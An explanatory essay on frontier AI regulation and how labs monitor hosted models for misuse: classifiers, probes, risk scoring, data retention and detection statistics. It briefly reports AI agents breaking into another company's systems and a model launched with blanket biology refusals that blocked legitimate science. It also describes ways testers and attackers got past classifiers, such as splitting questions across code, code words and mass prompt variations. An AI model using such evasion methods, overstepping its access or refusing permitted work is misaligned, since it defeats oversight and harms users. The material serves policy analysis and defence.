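# Does regulating frontier AI slow responsible labs more than malicious actors?

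## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties range from publishing a safety plan to stopping work altogether. Legislators defend them mainly as protection against catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that its makers cannot control. Many opponents accept that these dangers are real but argue that regulation makes the world less safe. They say it slows the companies that obey it, which already monitor how customers use their models and cut off those who seem to plan harm, while criminals ignore the law and carry on with models that nobody monitors.

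### Hosted models, open weights and frontier rules

A developer's control over how its model is used depends largely on where the model runs. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. A developer can keep this file on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request then passes through the developer's computers, and the developer can inspect it, refuse it, or close the customer's account. The same is true of chat apps such as ChatGPT.

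A developer can also publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the open-weight model in private and retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) supports open release but concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

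A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Lawmakers need a threshold they can measure, so they usually set one for the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and sometimes for revenue. A "responsible lab" is a developer that follows a published safety policy and monitors its services for misuse, though people in this debate disagree about which companies qualify.

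Rules for frontier AI companies come in four main kinds. Transparency rules require a developer to publish its safety policy and report serious incidents. Testing and audit rules require it to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and to let outsiders examine the results. Licensing rules require it to get a government's permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. A pause forbids training beyond a set level for a fixed time or until the developer meets a condition. Bills often mix these. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, as mostly a national version of existing state transparency laws, with full licensing only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

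According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of regulating AI models want to concentrate compliance on the companies that build them, so that everyone else can use the technology freely. The alternative is to regulate uses of AI, in hiring or medicine for instance, but Carnegie's researchers warn that this can be just as onerous, and often more so. Since supporters of frontier rules already intend them to burden labs, the objection has to show that this burden does harm.

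### Malicious users and careless developers

People who make the objection often speak of "bad actors", and the phrase covers people in very different positions.

A malicious user is someone like a fraudster or a would-be poisoner, who takes a finished model and puts it to a harmful purpose. Such a person can strip the safeguards from a published model but cannot push the technology forward. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026): anyone can use an open-weight model, but having the weights does not turn the user into a frontier lab. A careless or hostile developer is a company or a state programme that trains powerful models itself, and either neglects safety or means to do damage. It needs chips, electricity, engineers and a great deal of money. The pseudonymous danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, leans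 on the same fact to argue that organisations outside the frontier could not use today's open models to automate AI research, because the work takes too much computing power. (danielms works, by his or her own disclosure, for a company that serves open-weight models.)

A rule can slow careless companies without slowing malicious actors, or the reverse. If a country requires an audit of every company that trains a model above a compute threshold, a careless company there has to comply, but the audit doesn't affect a fraudster using a downloaded model. Screening of orders for synthetic DNA hinders someone trying to make a poison but places no requirements on AI labs.

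The fullest recent statement of the objection shifts between individuals and states. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account, and that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. Two pages later, the actors who escape regulation are authoritarian states with opaque research programmes. A cloud account is enough to run or adapt a published model but nowhere near enough to train a frontier one, which some states can afford to do. Koonin has a case about each group, but evidence that individuals are hard to find does not show that large training projects are, and a treaty's failure to bind a rival state is little evidence of what a fraudster will do.

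AI systems can also cause harm without a malicious customer asking for it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing that kind of attack requires a safeguard other than watching customers. Representative Ted Lieu cited the incident when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, on thezvi's reading, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis.

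### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than language models. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, urged researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground and give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise. In an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle argued that renunciation achieves nothing unless it is perfectly effective, because if 99.99 per cent of people comply, the remaining 0.01 per cent will develop the technology.

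Merkle's arithmetic works only if the holdouts can finish the job by themselves and the delay before they finish has no value. He states neither assumption. Both are more plausible for something a small team can complete from published papers than for something that requires a data centre. These writers were also not arguing against regulation in general. Kurzweil opposed abandoning whole fields, but he endorsed narrow prohibitions, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and wanted regulators to oversee the rest.

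The argument reached AI policy in its present form in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a debate that followed and reproduces the forecasts from Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected illegal labs to form in the pausing countries and train models remotely on hardware abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers would move to labs in countries without a pause, whose governments would seek investment to leap ahead. Safety research would have to wait for official approval. These forecasts are mostly about developers and where AI research would go, and do not depend on which model a criminal would download.

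Alexander's own summary is closer to the version people repeat now. He writes that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so without good enforcement against everyone else, the pause hurts exactly those companies and gains nothing. This conclusion depends heavily on enforcement being poor. He was also writing about a simple six-month pause, which he says no one in the debate was willing to defend. Later in the same essay, he allows that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds of AI going well.

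Another 2023 text, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, from the forum LessWrong, argues through four invented scenarios. In one, a frightened United States shuts its AI labs. Researchers move to India and Australia, work continues there and in China, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the research now happens in places less concerned with safety. In another, Congress requires a licence for any model above a compute threshold. Every useful open model becomes illegal, powerful models can be offered only through an API, and the profits of the three largest AI companies double.

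In the first scene, regulation ruins the labs that obey it. In the licensing story, it enriches them and, despite that world's other problems, moves powerful models onto servers where someone can monitor their use. The text presents its stories as archetypes rather than predictions, and some exclude each other by design. But anyone who uses these stories in an argument has to choose between them, since a rule that gives the leading labs a monopoly is a poor example of a rule that holds them back.

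By 2026 the dispute had moved to open weights. Alexander reports in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that defenders of open models answer calls for a ban with the line "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", adapted from the American slogan about guns. They argue that bad people will get the weights regardless and that good people need them for defence. The July open letter makes the second argument, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the later signatories, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign and published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban.

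The slogan fits the objection to frontier rules less well than it sounds, because it defends models whose use nobody monitors, while much of the objection depends on labs that do monitor use. One person can hold both views, but only by explaining why a company's monitoring of its users is valuable enough to protect from regulation but can still be given up by publishing the weights.

Over these twenty-six years, the argument's targets have changed more than its reasoning. Kurzweil and Merkle were responding to a call to abandon entire fields, and Belrose to a proposed moratorium. Opponents now use the same argument against duties to publish a safety plan or report an incident, which give much less research a reason to move elsewhere.

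### The four premises

Put as an argument about labs and malicious actors, the objection runs as follows.

1. Frontier rules slow the labs that comply with them.
2. Those labs already control misuse, by monitoring how people use their models.
3. Malicious actors have adequate models that lie outside the rules.
4. Slowing the complying labs therefore leaves the world less safe.

Premise 1 is surely true of a pause, but for lighter rules the question is how much they slow labs down. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates a duty to publish safety frameworks as only a minor gain, partly because most frontier companies publish them already. If that is right, meeting the substance of the duty should take those companies little extra time. Opponents cannot easily claim that a rule both repeats what labs already do and holds them back badly, though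 supporters must also accept that a rule that changes nothing protects nobody. The paperwork would still take time, but one of the LessWrong stories raises a more interesting worry, that a rule could use up safety effort without delaying the product much. In the story, a safety researcher must spend her days fixing a trivial regression in face recognition because the regulator's checklist requires it, while abilities that alarm her go unexamined.

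The claim in premise 2 covers only hosted models and their users, so it gives no assurance about a lab's own accidents. "Control" is also a strong word for a process whose success rate is an empirical question.

What counts as "adequate" in premise 3 depends on the crime, so the premise can be true of one harm and false of another. A model well behind the frontier may be good enough for writing fraudulent emails but of little help in making a pathogen. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, but he is somewhat reassured about bioterrorism because most past attackers have done so badly.

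Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. If malicious actors have adequate models elsewhere, a lab that blocks a dangerous customer mostly sends that customer to another model, so even good monitoring prevents little. If the alternatives are poor, the monitoring protects people, but premise 3 is false. Both premises can be true, but the better the unmonitored models are, the less the world loses by having fewer monitored ones. And when a rule delays a lab's next model, the lab can still monitor its current one. So if slowing the labs does damage, the damage must come mainly from something other than lost monitoring, and none of the premises covers it.

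### Slowed more, or less safe

Whether regulation slows responsible labs more than malicious actors is a question about its relative effects. Opponents usually want to conclude that regulation does net harm, which is a much stronger claim. Brake inspections take time and money from bus companies but not from car thieves, yet this doesn't mean they make the roads more dangerous, because their purpose is to prevent bus crashes.

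A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *L* be the number of months by which a rule delays the complying labs, and *M* the number by which it delays malicious actors. Let *g* be the harm that a month of lab progress prevents, for instance through better defensive tools, and *c* the harm that the same month causes, through accidents or through misuse that slips past the monitors. Let *m* be the harm averted by each month of delay to malicious actors, and *s* the harm that the rule averts directly, as when a mandatory test finds a flaw. If we treat each month as equal, which is a simplification, the change in expected harm is

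*L* × (*g* − *c*) − *M* × *m* − *s*

The relative claim is that *L* is larger than *M*, while the net-harm claim is that the whole expression is above zero. In the case that most favours the opponents, malicious actors lose no time. If the labs lose two months, and *g*, *c* and *s* have invented values of 5, 4 and 3, the result is −1, and the rule makes the world slightly safer. If *g* is 8 instead, the result is +5, a net harm. The delays are the same in both cases, and the verdict changes only because two months of lab progress are worth more in the second, which the relative claim does not take into account.

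The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the progress the labs lose would have prevented more harm, on balance, than the rule prevents in total. Opponents can give reasons for it. The signatories of the open-weights letter hold that defenders must have models as capable as the attackers', and delaying a strong defensive model could leave them without one. Alexander estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and he values that lead as time to get a warning and prepare. A rule that shortened the lead would reduce that time. If a pause speeds up reckless developers elsewhere, as Belrose forecasts, harm can rise even where the labs' own progress would have prevented little harm.

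Some people fully accept the relative claim and still favour a pause. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading labs would stop just before they build a dangerous system and spend their lead on safety research. If their rival is two years behind, they would stop for slightly less than two years, giving up almost all of their lead while the rival loses no time. Proponents think this would make everyone safer. The plan may well fail, since nobody can be sure how long the lead is or when the danger is near, but the unequal delay alone does not settle whether a pause is a good idea.

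Unequal delay can also occur without regulation. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another Effective Altruism Forum post ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless labs skip them and pull ahead. If slowing careful labs more than careless ones were enough reason to reject a measure, it would also be enough to reject the voluntary precautions that earn a lab the name "responsible". A binding rule might even narrow the gap between developers by requiring reckless labs to take precautions that cautious labs already take.

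Koonin explicitly makes the net-harm claim about one kind of rule. He argues that an international regime that constrained democracies but not their rivals would have the opposite of its intended effect, and he calls regulation that slows Western development without equally slowing others "strategic abdication". The same paper recommends that the United States require frontier labs to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He worries that such requirements can become compliance theatre and says they would not restrain anyone abroad, but he supports them because they would create accountability at home.

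## How does a lab monitor its API for misuse?

People who say labs already control misuse are referring to the checks that a provider runs before, during and after each request to a hosted model. Suppose someone who has broken into a company's network asks such a model for a script that collects passwords from the machines there. Several checks could stop that person from getting the script, though not every provider runs all of them.

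### From sign-up to answer

The intruder needs an account to send a request. A provider can ask new customers for a phone number and a payment card, require proof of identity for its more sensitive services, and turn away customers from countries it does not serve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists identity checks and geographic restrictions among the controls that developers use. These checks are the provider's main evidence of who a customer is, and they matter most after a ban, because someone who had to show a passport will struggle to open a second account. But the provider can't tell from them what a customer will ask for, and a thief can avoid them by using someone else's account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen credentials of business customers,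 which are hard to spot without monitoring the traffic.

The request then reaches a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of prohibited use. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model told to judge whether a text is harmful. A lab can set one up quickly, but running it on every request is slow and expensive, so some labs train smaller, specialised classifiers instead. Anthropic generates the training examples for its classifier from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block.

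A classifier that reads only the request or only the answer can miss misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past Anthropic's earlier system, which had a separate classifier for each. Some testers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The newer classifier reads the answer together with the request, in batches while the model is still writing, so the system can stop an answer partway. Testers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, about half the rate, although two bypasses are too few to estimate the ratio confidently.

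These classifiers see only text. A probe instead reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while working on a request. At each token (a word or part of a word) the probe computes a weighted sum,

*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

where *ψ* is the list of activations at that token, and *W* and *b* are values that the probe learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. A standard function turns *z* into a probability. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average *z* over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one stray spike does not condemn a whole answer. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no cost. It may also pick up a problem when the text looks harmless. On the other hand, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a lab generally has to retrain its probes for each new version of the model.

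Labs arrange their checks in a cascade, with those that need little computation first and those that need more later. In Anthropic's final design, a probe examines every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which works together with a probe. The first probe can be set to flag exchanges readily, because its false alarms lead to a closer look rather than a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement back to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on recognising objects in images, where a simple first layer discarded most of the negatives and left the heavier computation for doubtful cases.

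If the larger classifier also flags the request, the system can refuse, end the session or pass the request to a weaker model. The user may still not be a criminal. A script that collects passwords is useful to criminals, but also to penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own networks. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's strongest models block individual requests for plainly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic routes riskier dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do, through a Cyber Verification Program so that verified defenders can carry on. This relies on what the provider knows about the customer, because the request alone cannot show which side the customer is on.

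### Judging the whole account

Some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N" jailbreaking as one example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. An intruder might also spread the work over several days, asking for a map of the network on Monday, a password script on Tuesday, and a tool to compress and copy out the files on Wednesday. A network administrator could plausibly ask for each of these, but the sequence is more suspicious. To detect such patterns, the provider has to store requests and answers and compare them over time, sometimes across several accounts.

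Anthropic has published one method for turning such a history into a judgement, which Guru and colleagues call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- Threat, from 0 to 35 points, covers how clear the user's bad intent is, how skilled the user seems, whether outside intelligence points to the account, and what the user has done to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, from 0 to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm in question and how risky the means of access is. The API and coding agents score highest because they let a user automate actions.
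- Impact, from 0 to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the model's part in the operation.

The total, from 0 to 100, places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas security analysts traditionally multiply them, so that a zero for any one makes the risk zero. In their example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working program that can spread from machine to machine. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication gives 0, while addition gives 50 and brings the account to someone's attention. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

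Among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, the number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27). Requests for help moving from one machine to another inside a network were a much better marker. The 54 accounts that made them averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic is adjusting its classifiers and probes accordingly. But since every account had already been banned, these figures can't show how well the score separates attackers from innocent customers.

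Human investigators make the harder judgements. They can weigh context that classifiers handle poorly and follow leads from outside the provider's systems, but they are slow, and reading customers' conversations intrudes on their privacy. If an investigator confirms misuse, the provider can close the account and any others it can link to the same person. In severe cases it may inform the police. Anthropic also shares technical indicators and investigators' findings with partners in government and industry. Without that sharing, a company would not know that another had banned someone, and that person could resume the misuse on its service.

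### What a provider can do only with a hosted model

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer inspect requests or close accounts. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists rate limits and audits among the powers it gives up. The developer also loses the ability to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic did both with Fable 5, one of its strongest models in 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how, after someone reported a way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained an improved classifier to block that behaviour. Such a repair protects a hosted service without any action by its users. A developer that repairs an open-weight model can only publish a new version, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

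A provider can also withdraw a hosted model altogether. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 two weeks after the Trump administration imposed export controls. Withdrawal prevents new answers but doesn't recover the ones users already have.

Hosting the model also lets the provider keep logs. An investigator who learns of a new trick can search the logs for earlier uses, including attempts that no classifier flagged at the time.

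### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Because very few customers want to cause a catastrophe, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts, which makes it hard to act on. A hypothetical service might handle 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 seek help with severe misuse. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it gives 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

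A lab could then add a slower, more accurate classifier that runs only on the alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Conversations remaining | Severe misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any check | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the fast classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| After the careful classifier | about 90 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

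If a human reviewer takes ten minutes per case and works eight hours a day (also invented figures), the service needs about 23 reviewers to read the remaining cases. Without the careful classifier, it would need more than 2,000.

The example shows why the severity of the response to a case should depend on how many stages of review it has passed. Refusing one request by mistake is only a nuisance, so a provider can refuse automatically. Reporting eleven harmless customers to the police for every real suspect would be indefensible, so a person should review each case before the provider reports it. The example also makes an optimistic assumption, that the careful classifier clears 99 per cent of the harmless conversations that the fast one flagged. A virologist's questions may look alarming to both classifiers, and then many more false alerts get through. The two classifiers also miss about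 ten dangerous conversations a day, and the provider's best chance of finding those users is if they return.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring now takes much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The classifier that reads requests and answers together used about 50 per cent more computation than those earlier classifiers, but the final cascade uses less than one fortieth as much as that classifier. If the 23 per cent figure still holds for the older system, the new one adds roughly 1 per cent.

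Wrongly refusing legitimate work is now the larger burden. The classifiers have improved here too, at least for ordinary customers. In a trial on real traffic, the new cascade flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, whereas the old system refused 0.38 per cent. At 100 million exchanges a day, the new rate would still mean 50,000 flagged. But these classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a lab that is more worried about a model may restrict a much wider range of requests.

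Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. Blocked questions went to a weaker model. More than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But the effect on scientific work was severe. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 per cent to 56 per cent.

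In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and cut the biology-related switches by about 85 per cent. Health questions and ordinary coursework now mostly get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development until the company can offer vetted researchers another route. Anthropic also blocks some security tasks that it thinks are unlikely to be dangerous. It chose the broad block because refining the classifier before launch would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

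Monitoring also affects privacy, because a false alarm can leave a long record of an innocent conversation. By default, Anthropic deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but it may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years, according to *How long do you store personal data?*.

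Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a provider store their requests and answers, so providers have offered them zero data retention. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, but it can't review past exchanges. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks only become visible across several. For example, if an attacker sent three hundred variations on one prompt, these checks would treat each one as an unrelated request.

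In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its strongest models be stored for 30 days, even for organisations whose data it previously didn't retain. Its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If one is flagged, an approved reviewer can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI instead began testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions without keeping the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds, and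 OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of any problem.

Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement, in which the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and the customer's staff review the alerts. This suits a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, since the staff reviewing the alerts may be involved. While Anthropic prepares the new system, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that the real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but by the company's own reasoning about retention, slow or scattered misuse is harder to detect without stored logs.

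### Can monitoring work if users can trick the model?

No developer has made a model that reliably resists every jailbreak. Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argues that a lab could still prevent catastrophic misuse. His argument depends on attackers needing a lot of help. A non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably have to ask hundreds of questions or more, and the lab only has to catch one of them to ban and report the person.

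His plan starts by removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data. Customers who need that knowledge would use a separate model, at perhaps five times the price, after proving their identity with a document such as a passport. Several classifiers would monitor this service. Some might be given only part of a conversation, or a paraphrase of it, so that one trick would be unlikely to work on them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges and refer anyone who seemed to be planning an attack to the FBI. Before relying on these safeguards, the lab would have teams of biologists and AI specialists try to get about 50 dangerous questions past them.

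The arithmetic is striking. If the monitors catch each dangerous question with probability *p*, the chance of catching a user at least once in *n* questions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Greenblatt assumes that people can read only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of questions, and that a competent attacker's question has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. An attacker who asks 100 questions would then have a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught. With 200 such attackers, at least one would probably go undetected. He therefore suggests that if more than three FBI investigations are open at once, the lab must shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

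The formula assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each question. If an attacker finds a wording that the monitors never recognise, all 100 questions get through, and Greenblatt accepts that the plan would then fail. He expects such a wording to be hard to find because the lab would ban people while they were still experimenting. Anthropic's tests lend this some support, since testers sent hundreds of thousands of queries to find a handful of serious bypasses, and an ordinary customer who tried that would risk a ban early on. But an attacker can also practise privately on open-weight models and use only the finished technique on the monitored service. Greenblatt wants the lab's own test teams to do the same.

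The chance of detection depends on the number of questions as well as the catch rate. With ten questions instead of 100, it falls to 40 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent. A commenter on the post argued that models with superhuman skill in some field, such as finding toxic substances, might give dangerous help in a handful of answers. Greenblatt thought a person could check every request to such a narrow service, but he still found the prospect frightening.

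He reasons differently about cybercrime because tens of thousands of people may already hack for a living. He thinks AI adds to the damage mainly by making their labour cheaper, so a lab could let through many bad requests before the harm became very large. He guesses that a lab might have to keep criminal requests below about 100,000 to keep the damage under $100 million. This reasoning was reasonable for the chatbots of early 2024, but it fits less well now that a user can set an agent to carry out whole stages of an intrusion, as in the espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues describe, because one instruction can replace a great deal of labour.

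Another commenter, who tests models for biological-weapons risk, objected that the post left out the hard part, open models. Greenblatt agreed and added a note that his measures don't address misuse of open models and that preventing it would require other steps, such as not releasing the weights of dangerously capable models. His calculation can therefore be right for a hosted service even if attackers have adequate open models.

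## What does monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Greenblatt had to assume how often monitors would catch a dangerous question. Outsiders can't measure the real rate, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that do the monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on users they have banned, but these contain very little about anyone the companies missed.

### The 832 banned accounts

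The 832 accounts that Anthropic scored for risk come from a study of cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues selected them from the accounts that the company banned in that period, choosing those with enough detail on record to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They then summarised what each user had done and identified the methods they had used.

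Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Two-thirds used Claude to write malware, while far fewer used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Four in five misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands itself. Their risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat app or the API.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 methods on average and the most skilled about 20. This surprisingly small gap suggests that the model supplies knowledge novices lack, although asking for a method is much easier than making it work on a victim's network.

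The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving on to more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Better monitoring could have done so by catching more of the dangerous users, and also by uncovering the more serious part of a user's work, which would raise that account's score.

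A hypothetical example shows how large the first effect would have to be to explain the whole increase. Suppose 1,000 minor offenders and 500 dangerous ones misuse the service in each half of the year. If the monitors catch 20 per cent of both groups in the first half, they ban 200 minor offenders and 100 dangerous ones, so a third of the banned users are dangerous. If they catch 51 per cent of the dangerous group in the second half but still 20 per cent of the other, they ban 255 dangerous users and 200 minor ones. The dangerous share rises to 56 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Relative to the catch rate for minor offenders, the rate for dangerous ones would have to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

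That would require a large improvement in detection, but Anthropic did make relevant improvements. In September 2025, about halfway through the study, it discovered a large espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company then expanded its detection of new threat patterns and improved its cyber classifiers.

Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what users asked for. Attempts to list the user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more common, and phishing became 8.6 per cent less common. This fits their view that attackers now use AI later in an attack, but monitors that had become better at spotting intruders would have recorded the same shift. Some of the increase is probably real, since newer models can do more of an attack by themselves, but the study can't separate the two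 causes.

### Misuse in seven areas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, in which rival developers covertly copy a model's abilities. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it cautions that they aren't typical.

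Monitoring caught some people only after they had done serious damage. One French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. An extortion group used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that relies on an account's history works poorly against attacks this fast, because attackers may have stolen the data before anyone reads the alert.

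Claude was more likely to refuse when users were open about what they wanted. It refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards were less consistent in the rest of that user's work. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but helped with many of the software tools they needed. In several of the report's cases, people bypassed the safeguards.

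Other misuse looked ordinary in any single exchange. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio had assured users that everyone on the apps was human. Each exchange resembled the role-play on a legitimate companion app and did not show that users were being deceived and charged. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Any buyer might need these, but the manager was using them to evade European trade controls.

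In biology it is often unclear whether a user is misusing a model. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that most of the help these models gave was clerical.

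In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project's explicit aim was to weaken a virus. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these were experienced researchers looking for new compounds, which they described mostly as medicines. Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the scientists intended harm and doesn't claim that they did, so counting these cases as monitoring failures assumes an intent that hasn't been established.

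Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones can hide their purpose. If so, monitoring works best against the people who are least able to do great harm. Catching them is still useful, because much of the worry about AI is that it will make such people more capable. But a large number of bans is weak evidence that monitoring also stops skilled actors.

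Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse Anthropic detected involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stricter safeguards may be the reason. Fewer attackers may also have been able to get access to them, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse.

### Does OpenAI's evidence agree?

OpenAI monitors a different service, with broadly similar findings. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). CyberScoop, covering the October report, describes hackers who mostly used AI to speed up established methods. Anthropic's cases from 2026 are larger, with individuals attacking dozens of victims in parallel. Even so, none of its cyber cases depended on a technique new to defenders, and the main change is that an attack now takes much less labour.

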